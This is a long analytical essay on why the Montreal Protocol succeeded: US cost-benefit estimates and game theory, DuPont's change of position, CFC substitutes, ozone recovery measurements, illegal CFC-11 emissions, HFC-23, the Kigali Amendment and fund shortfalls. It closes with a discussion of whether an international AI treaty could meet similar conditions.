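The benefits come from preventing skin cancers and cataracts. EPA projected that without controls, more than 5 million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce that number to 200,000.

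If the United States had acted alone, it would only have postponed ozone loss, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. On these figures, the delay would still have been worth 65 times its cost. With the treaty, the benefits rose to 170 times the cost.

The figures are very uncertain, and Sunstein accepts that EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. Much of the harm lies far in the future, so its present value depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down later benefits. A dollar of benefit in 2100 counts as about 11 cents in 1987 at a 2% rate, and less than half a cent at 5%. EPA's later modelling, which Willi and colleagues cite, puts the American deaths avoided at about 1.6 million, a third of the earlier figure. But even if EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained more than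 six times the cost by acting alone.

Sunstein's rough worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, leaves a narrower margin. Benefits up to 2060 come to $1,131 billion and costs to $235 billion, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. At that ratio, a country acting alone would break even only if its own people received about a fifth of the worldwide benefit of its cuts. The United States might have come out slightly ahead, since it was rich and many of its people were at high risk of skin cancer.

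Sunstein's argument can still hold despite this, because he is explaining what governments did, and they acted on the figures they had. He says that in the late 1980s no systematic analysis suggested that the treaty was a bad deal for the United States.

### Why this was not a prisoner's dilemma

EPA's figures cover three of the four possible outcomes. In the missing one, other countries cut CFCs and the United States does not. If the benefits of each side's cuts simply add up, the other countries' cuts would be worth 3,575 − 1,373 = 2,202 to the United States, at no cost to it. The full set of American payoffs, in billions of dollars, is then:

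| | Other countries don't cut | Other countries cut |
|---|---|---|
| United States doesn't cut | 0 | 2,202 |
| United States cuts | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The United States gains another $1,352 billion by cutting, whatever other countries do, so it has no reason to free-ride by enjoying their cuts without making its own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Raising the American cost from $21 billion to $2,000 billion, with everything else unchanged, produces that pattern:

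| | Other countries don't cut | Other countries cut |
|---|---|---|
| United States doesn't cut | 0 | 2,202 |
| United States cuts | −627 | 1,575 |

In either case, the United States now does better by not cutting. If every other country faces similar payoffs and reasons the same way, nobody cuts, and the United States gets nothing instead of $1,575 billion.

The difference depends on the cost of a country's cuts (*c*), the benefit it gets from those cuts alone (*b*), and the benefit it gets if every country cuts (*B*).

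- If *c* is less than *b*, the country gains by acting alone.
- If *c* is between *b* and *B*, the country gains from a treaty but would do better still by free-riding on it.
- If *c* is greater than *B*, the country loses even if everyone complies.

For ozone, EPA's figures put the United States firmly in the first position. Sunstein argues that the Kyoto Protocol put it in the last, because some of the most influential analyses suggested that the country would lose money even with full compliance. Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, calls the United States a "privileged actor" on ozone, a term he takes from the economist Mancur Olson for an actor that gains so much from solving a shared problem that it will pay for the solution on its own.

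### Other governments faced different payoffs

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, lists protecting the ozone layer among problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, at least in their simplest form. This can be consistent with Sunstein's figures, which come from Barrett's work, because they describe only the United States, and a smaller country would have gained much less by acting alone.

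The benefit a country gets from its own cuts depends on how much it cuts and how many of its people the cuts protect. The cost depends only on how much it cuts. If people everywhere face the same risk and governments value their health equally, then:

benefit ÷ cost of acting alone = 65 × (country's population ÷ US population)

The United States had about 242 million people in 1987. On EPA's figures, a country with fewer than about 4 million people, such as New Zealand or Ireland, would have lost by acting alone. If EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, the threshold rises to about 37 million, more than the population of most countries at the time.

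Developing countries had weaker incentives than the formula suggests. Sunstein notes that skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so countries where most people have dark skin had less to gain. They wanted payment before they would give up CFCs. Barrett argues that the payments shifted the free-rider problem to rich countries. Those countries no longer had to persuade poor ones to cut CFCs without compensation, but they had to persuade one another to contribute, and each would have preferred to let the others pay.

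Sunstein's account fits the European Community poorly. The Community had about 320 million people, so by his calculation it should have gained at least as much as the United States from acting alone. Yet it resisted controls for years. Sunstein suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own interests. He also describes how heavily Imperial Chemical Industries influenced the British government, which valued the foreign currency that CFC exports earned. If producers could outweigh the national interest in Europe, the behaviour of American producers also needs explaining.

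### What the White House knew in May 1987

Even in the United States, the economic case came late. In November 1986, the State Department had set out the American objectives of an early freeze followed by cuts that could eventually reach 95%. By spring 1987, several cabinet agencies wanted the White House to review these objectives. The papers for the decisive discussion are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

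The president's Council of Economic Advisers told the meeting that a freeze and a 20% cut would bring benefits about 100 times the costs. These measures would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. The economists also considered whether people could simply protect themselves from the sun, and replied that being able to go outside freely was "surely worth a lot" to people.

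Benedick, who briefed the council that day, later called the analysis a major break in the dispute. The analysis probably helped the American position survive, but the State Department had adopted that position six months earlier for other reasons. Congress was also pressing for cuts. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging President Reagan to seek a prompt cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

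The economists' figures also supported only a modest treaty. The economists estimated that a further 30% cut would prevent just 78,700 more deaths, less than a tenth as many as the earlier steps. Halving CFCs would have made the Antarctic hole permanent, but the models behind this estimate left out the reactions on polar clouds, so they made a partial cut look almost sufficient. That December, EPA's head, Lee Thomas, said he expected no ozone loss beyond natural variation if the world followed the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The cost-benefit case therefore explains the first treaty better than it explains the phase-out that followed.

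The White House papers give another reason for wanting a treaty. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had led to a court order requiring EPA to publish a proposed decision on further American rules by 1 December 1987. American companies might therefore soon face limits that their foreign competitors would escape, and the papers list avoiding this disadvantage as an important American objective. Without a treaty, American producers would probably still have been regulated at home.

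### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, could survive without the product because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. No more than about two dozen companies made nearly all of the world's supply, so a few decisions could change the industry.

In the 1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but the company itself would judge when that had happened. One of its senior executives told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company announced its support for international limits, although it still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. Early in March 1988 Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, turned down a request from three senators to stop production. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

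The scientific evidence best explains the second change. The treaty, the lawsuit and the market for substitutes were much the same on 24 March as they had been three weeks earlier, but the panel's findings were new, and they met the condition DuPont had set for itself. Science explains the 1986 decision less well, because nobody had yet established what was causing the Antarctic hole. DuPont called a freeze a justified precaution, which is a much weaker claim than saying that harm had been proven.

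The prospect of US-only rules fits the events of 1986 better. American producers had already lost ground to foreign rivals after the spray-can ban. A company that expects limits at home has good reason to want them abroad too. DuPont warned that a treaty needed the widest possible membership, or production would move to countries that had not signed.

Limits could even have raised producers' profits for a while. Suppose a company sells 100 units of CFCs at $1 each and spends 95 cents making each one, for a profit of $5. If a limit halves its sales and the shortage pushes the price up to $1.30, the profit rises to 50 × 35 cents, or $17.50. The higher profit could lead a company to support limits on CFCs, but it would not be a reason to stop making them.

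European officials suspected a different commercial motive. They thought American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Sunstein thinks American producers probably did see an opportunity in products where they had an advantage over foreign rivals, though he says the reasons for the shift remain unclear. Barrett partly supports this in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), where he writes that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty opened markets for the new chemicals as it closed the old ones. He counts this among the "unusually favourable" conditions for solving the ozone problem. But an opportunity to develop substitutes doesn't show that the companies already had them, and DuPont had stopped its research on them in the early 1980s.

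Fear of lawsuits is the hardest motive to assess. A company that kept selling CFCs after an official panel had blamed them would have looked bad in court, especially if it had publicly promised to stop. But someone with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that ozone loss had caused their tumour, or that DuPont's gases rather than another company's were responsible. Damage to DuPont's reputation was a more immediate risk. Sunstein thinks public relations probably mattered a good deal, particularly because CFCs were not very profitable.

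DuPont most likely backed a treaty in 1986 because it expected US limits on CFCs, and gave up CFCs in 1988 because it could no longer dispute the science in public. Both decisions were easier because DuPont earned so little of its money from CFCs. A company that depended entirely on them might have kept arguing even after reading the panel's report.

### Were the substitutes ready?

The strongest reply to the easy-case view is that the substitutes were a result of the treaty, not a condition that existed before it. Edward Parson, whose history of the ozone negotiations Sunstein often cites, argues that the treaty's limits and expert assessments produced them. The social scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor make a similar argument in their book *Fixing the Climate*.

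Official documents from the time support them on timing. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), published almost a year after the treaty, calculates how costs would change if chemical substitutes arrived late. After the treaty took effect in 1989, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, was still reviewing EPA's efforts to find out whether the substitutes were safe. According to the White House papers of 1987, early cuts would push companies to develop alternatives, and some in industry preferred a firm decision with advance notice to continued delay.

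It was also unclear whether the substitutes would be cheap. In *The High Cost of Cool*, Ben Lieberman, a critic of the phase-out, put its cost at $445 to $994 for each American household. With nearly 100 million households, that comes to between about $45 billion and $100 billion, or two to five times EPA's estimate for halving CFC use, though Lieberman was counting a faster and complete phase-out. Sunstein reports that innovation made the original treaty cost less than EPA expected. Even Lieberman's highest figure is less than a tenth of the benefit that EPA expected from American action alone.

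Sabel and Victor argue that the substitutes came from experimentation, according to a summary by the International Science Council (2022). In their account, governments shared only a "thin" consensus about the danger, and the treaty gave few details about how to meet its limits. Chemical companies and local regulators had to work that out by experimenting, and regular reviews helped everyone learn what had worked. Victor thinks that people who study the treaty have paid too little attention to this process.

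Barrett describes the incentive that kept it going:

1. The treaty's technical panel identifies an alternative to a controlled chemical.
2. Governments use the panel's advice to phase the chemical out.
3. Other companies see that a workable alternative will lead to new limits, and therefore to a guaranteed market, so they look for more alternatives.

This process could correct cost estimates that were too high, which matters because regulators usually have to rely on industry for them. A company that overstates the difficulty of replacing CFCs risks losing customers to a rival that succeeds in replacing them.

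Sunstein could accept all of this. Governments had to decide in 1987, before the process had produced anything, and low estimates of the cost made them willing to start. The Council of Economic Advisers had itself called such estimates "speculative". Officials were betting that companies would find substitutes, and the treaty made this more likely by rewarding the companies that did.

### Solvents in the electronics industry

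Electronics is a good test because manufacturers had no obvious replacement for CFC-113. They used it after soldering to clean circuit boards of residue from flux, a substance that helps solder stick. It was cheap and didn't damage delicate parts. When EPA modelled in 1988 how particular industries might do better than expected, it included a switch to other chemicals for sprays but greater conservation for solvents.

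Alternatives to CFC-113 were already emerging. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and Petroferm, a small chemical firm, announced a cleaner based on terpenes, compounds found in citrus peel. The next obstacle was American military specifications, which favoured CFC-113 and which many civilian manufacturers also followed. Engineers from industry, EPA and the Defense Department tested other cleaners against CFC-113 on the same kinds of circuit board, and the results gave the military a reason to accept the alternatives.

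Some manufacturers switched to washing circuit boards with water, and others changed the flux so that the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, stopped using CFC-113 in its factories by early 1992 and reported that it had saved more than it spent.

This history largely supports Parson, Sabel and Victor. Many of the solutions came from companies that used CFC-113 rather than those that made it, and some needed no replacement chemical. Profit from substitutes cannot explain what happened here, because CFC producers lost much of this market. The savings Northern Telecom found had probably been available for years, but few people looked for them while CFC-113 was cheap and legal.

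The electronics industry was also easier to change than it first appeared. The largest companies had skilled engineers and could alter one manufacturing step without changing what they sold. The terpene cleaner came out only four months after governments signed the treaty, so its developers must have started before the signing. By the time of the signing, though, companies had been expecting some kind of limit for more than a year.

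The same treaty worked more slowly on methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. According to Jehn, American farmers delayed the phase-out by several years by lobbying for exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", although research already indicated that they could replace the gas fairly easily. Electronics companies had put their engineers to work on alternatives to CFC-113 because they expected to lose it, but farmers had reason to hope for an exemption, which made lobbying a better use of their effort.

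## Whether the rules have held and the ozone layer is recovering

Substitutes made it possible to stop producing CFCs. Scientists have to measure the air to find out whether countries really stopped and whether ozone has responded.

The chlorine and bromine compounds over Antarctica peaked around 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) quotes Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), as saying they have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole. He must mean a third of the increase above that level. A one-third fall in the total from its peak of about 4,900 parts per trillion of equivalent chlorine would leave about 3,300, but the figures from Salawitch and colleagues add up to about 4,370 for 2020.

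### Separating falling chlorine from the weather

Ozone over Antarctica can rise because there is less chlorine or because the winter was mild. In March 2025 Peidong Wang and Susan Solomon of MIT, with colleagues, published a study in *Nature* that separated the two statistically. They used fingerprinting, a method that climate scientists developed to identify human influence on temperature:

1. They ran models of climate and chemistry many times, with the same decline in ozone-depleting substances but different starting weather. Averaging the runs cancels most of the weather. What remains is the change in ozone that falling chlorine should cause in each month and at each height.
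2. They used the differences between runs to work out how closely weather alone could imitate that pattern.
3. They compared the pattern with satellite measurements from 2005 onwards.

In simplified form, the comparison is a sum over every month and height:

match = sum of (observed ozone trend × expected ozone trend)

A run of mild springs would also raise ozone, but some of the increase would come in the wrong months or at the wrong heights, so it would match the expected pattern less closely. By 2018 the team could say with 95% confidence that weather had not caused the match.

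Falling chlorine has its clearest effect early in the season. When the hole is at its worst, almost no ozone is left between 14 and 20 kilometres, so slightly less chlorine hardly changes the minimum, but it does slow the decline towards it. A fall in equivalent chlorine from 4,900 to 4,370 is about 11%. The speed of the main cycle that destroys Antarctic ozone depends on the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, so if that also fell by 11%, the cycle would run about 20% slower. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, says the hole has been forming later in recent years and takes this as a sign of healing, according to Rediff (2026).

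The MIT result depends on the models simulating natural variation accurately, because a model with too little of it would make any match look more significant than it is. The team used several models to reduce this risk. The fingerprint was also clearest in 2018. Ozone was below normal in 2022 and 2023, which *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* attributes to weaker atmospheric circulation and the eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano.

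### The small hole of 2025 and the large hole of 2026

The table's figures for 2025 and 2026 show how much the weather can hide the long-term trend in the ozone layer. The 2025 figures come from WMO and IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), and the 2026 figures from MeteoWeb's *Il buco nell'ozono del 2026 è tra i più grandi del decennio* (2026), an Italian account of the NOAA and NASA results.

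| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.9 million km², 9 September | 27.1 million km², 18 September |
| Rank by average area | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |

In mid-September 2025 the Antarctic stratosphere warmed, which slowed ozone loss, and the polar vortex broke up early. The hole closed on 1 December, the earliest date since 2019. In August and September 2026, the large-scale atmospheric waves that normally rise from below and disturb the vortex were weak. As a result, NOAA scientist Amy Butler told MeteoWeb, the vortex's strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole, which enlarged the area with ideal conditions for ozone loss.

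Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had stayed at their 2000 peak. That is a reduction of about 0.135 million square kilometres a year over 26 years. A change in the weather made the hole's average area grow by 6.3 million square kilometres between 2025 and 2026, which equals about 47 years of reduction at that rate. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman giving a range equivalent to 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres, which would put the figure between about 30 and 60 years.

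The same figures show how long it would take to detect recovery from the hole's area alone. If the weather in each year is independent of the last, a trend is twice as large as its standard error after roughly:

years needed = (7 × typical weather effect ÷ yearly trend)^(2/3)

If weather typically changes the area by 3 million square kilometres, about half the difference between 2025 and 2026, this gives 29 years. Counting from 2000, the area would not show whether the ozone layer is recovering until about 2029. Fingerprinting gave an answer sooner because it uses information about months and heights that a single yearly figure leaves out.

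Rankings can also mislead. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 but the 14th smallest since satellite records began in 1979, because nine holes before 1992 were smaller. The 2026 hole was less severe than its area suggests. Ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units on 17 October, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006.

### When the hole should close

According to WMO, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *2024 Antarctic ozone hole ranks 7th-smallest since recovery began* (2024) also gives 2066 for the Antarctic. In 2025, NOAA and NASA expected the Antarctic hole to recover around the late 2060s. In 2026, MeteoWeb and The Pulse of NH reported that scientists expected recovery by the 2070s, but neither explained the later date.

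The large ozone hole of 2026 is not a good reason to change the projected recovery date, because projections depend on how fast chlorine and bromine will decline, and one year's weather doesn't affect that.

*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leaks of feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, could delay recovery by seven years. Down To Earth (2026) gives the new date as about 2073, which implies an original date of 2066. But this estimate is for the middle latitudes, where WMO expects ozone to recover by about 2040. The 2066 and 2040 dates are consistent only if 2066 is when equivalent chlorine returns to its 1980 level there. Ozone can recover earlier than chlorine because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions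 that destroy ozone.

The same leaks would also send extra chlorine to the Antarctic, which would probably delay recovery there too, though not necessarily by seven years. The change may also be smaller than it looks. The early 2070s are well within the 2022 assessment's range of 2049 to 2077 for the Antarctic, and "by the 2070s" could even mean the late 2060s. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), a Greek report on data that the European Space Agency released on 26 November, still puts recovery in the 2060s.

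The 2026 assessment should give a firmer date. Under the timetable NOAA published, the scientists were to submit the executive summary in September 2026 and the full report on 31 December. NOAA expected the summary to come out late that year.

### Finding the source of illegal CFC-11

All these dates assume that countries obey the rules. The clearest breach involved CFC-11. Nearly all permitted production of it had ended in 2010, but in May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012.

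Scientists can estimate emissions from the concentration because they know roughly how quickly CFC-11 breaks down:

emissions = (concentration ÷ lifetime) − yearly fall in concentration

From 2002 to 2012, the air held an average of about 250 parts per trillion of CFC-11, and the concentration fell by about 2.1 a year. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so about 4.8 parts per trillion broke down each year, and new emissions must have replaced 2.7 of that. By 2015–2017 the concentration was about 230 and falling by only 1 a year. About 4.4 was breaking down each year, so emissions must have been adding about 3.4, a quarter more than before. Montzka's team also found that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes, while countries were reporting almost no production.

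The team could not explain the increase by the CFC-11 still leaking from old foam and refrigerators. Changes in the winds might have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase by altering how much CFC-depleted air came down from the stratosphere. Two other measurements pointed to a real source. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres widened, so the extra gas was coming from the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial pollutants.

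In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located much of the source using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations take frequent readings, which jump when the wind brings polluted air. For each jump, the team used a weather model to trace where the air had been near the ground over the previous weeks. One reading can't identify a source, because the air may have crossed several regions, but hundreds of readings taken in different winds can.

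Suppose air that has crossed only Shandong arrives on Monday with 10 parts per trillion more CFC-11 than clean air. On Tuesday, air that has spent just as long over Shandong but has also crossed South Korea arrives with 11 parts per trillion more. South Korea would have added about 1 part per trillion. The real calculation solves for many regions at once and allows for errors in the wind data.

Using air measurements, Rigby's team found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces admitted in interviews to using CFC-11 to blow insulating foam, which suggested why emissions had risen.

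The rest of the increase remained unexplained, partly because stations detect emissions only from land upwind of them. Scientists had few or no suitable long-term measurements near India, Russia, the Middle East and most of Africa and South America. For several years since then, governments have discussed filling these gaps, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 annual global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, back to their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen to about their earlier level.

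The direct damage was small. Extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year for six years total 78,000 tonnes, less than a tenth of one year's global CFC production in the 1980s. The companies probably produced much more than 78,000 tonnes, because foam holds most of the gas and leaks it over decades.

The breach is more worrying for what it revealed about enforcement. The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and those reports left out the illegal factories. Scientists found them about five years after emissions began to rise, using monitoring stations that happened to be downwind. If the factories had been in a region without stations, they would have raised global emissions just as much, but investigators would have had far less idea where to look. Still, emissions fell within about two years once scientists named a region.

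Governments have also become willing to punish breaches. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), early CFC substitutes that damage ozone less. *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN talks, says this was the first such suspension under the treaty.

### Leaks that the treaty permits

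The feedstock exemption may delay the ozone layer's recovery more than the illegal CFC-11 did. Governments excluded feedstock from the limits because they believed that only 0.5% of it escaped and that production would decline. Reimann and colleagues now estimate that 3.6% of production escapes.

Feedstock use has grown as well. Down To Earth reports that it rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, or about 4% a year. That is close to the growth in uses of CFCs other than sprays before the Montreal Protocol. Together, the two errors mean that emissions in 2024 were about 19 times what they would have been at the 2000 level of use with 0.5% leakage:

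2.63 × (3.6 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 19

Reimann's estimate of a seven-year delay, with a range of six to eleven years, assumes that factories keep leaking at the current rate. Companies could reduce the leaks by fitting better equipment, without giving up the chemicals. Governments adopted a decision on minimising these emissions in 2024 but postponed a further decision on feedstocks in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

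Ending the exemption would probably take an amendment, so it would be harder than tightening a limit.

Some other ozone-depleting substances are hard to eliminate or remain outside the rules. Airlines still use halon-1301 to put out fires on aircraft because they lack an effective alternative. Nitrous oxide also depletes ozone, and Lesotho argues that it is the last such substance the treaty doesn't control. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the treaty's experts to assess the gas. It then withdrew the proposal but said it might try again.

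### Missing emissions of HFC-23

A similar discrepancy, over HFC-23, has lasted much longer than the one over CFC-11. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and as a feedstock for plastics such as Teflon. HFC-23 does not harm ozone, but under the treaty a tonne of it counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and countries are supposed to destroy as much of it as practicable.

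The treaty's expert panels told governments in November 2025 that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. Based on the treaty's global warming value for the gas, that excess is equivalent to 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The experts found no new industry that could explain the gap, which opened in 2015. The market that had paid factories to destroy HFC-23 under a UN climate scheme ended the same year. The technology panel called any link speculative, though some factories may have stopped destroying the gas once nobody paid them. Some delegates doubted the value of asking the panels for another update. Their impatience is understandable after CFC-11, when identifying the region responsible took measurements near the source.

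### The Kigali Amendment

HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do not destroy ozone as those chemicals do, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Switching to HFCs still reduced warming at first. By the treaty's ratings, a tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate about an eighth as much as a tonne of the CFC-12 it replaced. Releasing eight times as much would cancel that advantage, and demand for cooling is growing quickly.

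Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs into the treaty in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. It reduces HFCs gradually without banning them completely. India, for example, must freeze its production and consumption in 2028, then cut them 10% by 2032 and 85% by 2047. If all countries comply fully, the amendment could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

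By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Kazakhstan were among the 22 that had not. Ten years is slow compared with the adjustments that brought forward the end of CFCs. But governments had to add a new group of chemicals, and they were using an ozone treaty to solve a climate problem, which was a side effect of the treaty's earlier success.

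### Less money than before

Ending the last HCFC production and cutting HFCs will both cost developing countries money in the next few years. In July 2026 the treaty's technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund, which pays their compliance costs, would need $1.28–1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The panel later lowered the range to $1.23–1.69 billion, allAfrica reported.

Governments meeting in Kigali in November agreed on $695 million, according to allAfrica and VietnamPlus (2026). That is just over half the lowest estimate, and 28% less than the record $965 million that KT Press (2026) gives for 2024–2026. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money, compared with the $475 million that IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) gives for 2021–2023. The other $335 million is carried over.

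Donors had argued in July that the estimates were inflated. Australia and the United States said the previous budget far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. The carry-over supports their argument. If all of it came from the $965 million budget for 2024–2026, the Fund used only about $630 million in that period, so the new budget would allow slightly more spending than the last one did.

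But that comparison is a poor guide to future needs. Countries may have spent slowly because many were still drawing up their HFC plans, and carrying out those plans will cost more. China, Indonesia and others said their needs were increasing. Developing countries also have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

The treaty's administration is also short of money. Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, warned in July that on current plans the secretariat's cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031, after which it would be unable to serve the treaty's members. The 2022 assessment projects that the Antarctic hole will not recover until about 35 years after that.

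## Whether AI meets the conditions that made the ozone treaty possible

Campaigners for an international agreement on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that one is possible. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that works on the harms of digital technology, released a podcast episode about the protocol in September 2025. The accompanying newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, says that "inevitability is a spell" and that the ozone story helps to break it.

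Only 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature in 1987, and it took decades to reach 198 parties. Your Undivided Attention's episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* gets this wrong. Co-host Tristan Harris said that 198 countries "all got together" in the 1980s, according to a transcript, and the Center for Humane Technology's official page for the episode (2025) has representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" coming to Montreal to sign. The UN had 159 members in 1987 and has 193 now. The mistake makes the precedent look less useful than it is, because an AI treaty that needed every country to join on its first day would be much harder to start.

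Susan Solomon, the guest, put the first group at about 25, which is right. But she described the 1987 treaty as only a freeze, when it also scheduled cuts of 20% and 50%. She also said that spray cans accounted for 75% of the world's CFC use when the ozone hole opened. Their share had fallen to about a third by 1983, according to UNEP's figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12, so consumers controlled less of the problem than she suggested.

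*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) uses the same precedent to support a more radical plan, in which a single international body would develop the most advanced AI and a moratorium would apply everywhere else. In its account, scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the world moved to "the safer HFC technology". But scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole when governments signed, and the first treaty only halved CFC use. The account also omits the HCFCs that came before HFCs, and HFCs are safer only for ozone. Many have hundreds or thousands of times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, weight for weight (The Indian Express). The treaty never gave one organisation a monopoly on making CFCs, so it is a precedent for the moratorium but not for the consortium.

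### Writers who think ozone was a special case

Other writers credit the treaty to unusually favourable conditions. An opinion article in Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, lists solid scientific consensus, visible damage and available replacement technology. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* points to the small number of companies involved, which meant few could block a deal. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* gives more weight to the money and extra time that developing countries received, and to binding schedules that gave industry the confidence to invest.

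Some of these accounts also make reaching agreement in 1987 look easier than it was. Measurements outside Antarctica had not yet shown a clear loss of ozone, so the consensus and the visible damage mostly came after the treaty. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes that science drove the policy, or that governments needed a single international assessment to act.

Substitutes were not ready either when DuPont endorsed limits in 1986, and Solomon calls the story that companies had replacements waiting an "urban myth". *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says instead that producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. Adil Najam, a scholar of international relations, makes a more careful claim in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. He says the market leaders expected their expertise to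 let them switch faster than new rivals in countries such as Mexico and India.

The conditions that held in 1987 were therefore weaker than those usually listed. Governments faced a plausible danger and had a reasonable hope of finding substitutes and, from 1990, a way to pay poorer countries. A fair comparison has to judge AI against these weaker conditions, because the ozone case didn't meet the stricter ones either.

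### Could safer AI be the substitute?

Governments would need to restrict only the most dangerous forms of AI, and this is the best answer to the objection that nothing can replace AI in the way a new refrigerant replaced CFC-12. Hausenloy and two colleagues would not restrict narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. One of the colleagues, Andrea Miotti, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he called for a ban only on superintelligence, meaning fully autonomous AI vastly more capable than humans. On this view, a hospital that wants help with scans already has a substitute in narrow AI. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricted CFC refrigerants but left refrigerators legal.

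The substitute also doesn't have to exist before the rule. Solomon's example in Your Undivided Attention is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less of several pollutants before anyone knew how to do it. Car executives told Congress that it was impossible, but a General Motors engineer privately told a committee staff member that the company could build a clean car if the law demanded one. Manufacturers met the requirement, somewhat late, with the catalytic converter.

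AI has no equivalent of the tests available to chemists and car makers. A laboratory can measure how a new refrigerant reacts and calculate its ozone-depleting potential before anyone sells it, and an inspector can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter a model's results, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Regulators would therefore struggle to tell whether an AI system complied with a law requiring it to be safe.

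The cost of safer AI designs is a less convincing objection. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that these designs carry a "safety tax", because less restricted systems are more capable and sell better. But CFC substitutes cost more too, and the treaty dealt with that by limiting everybody's CFCs at once.

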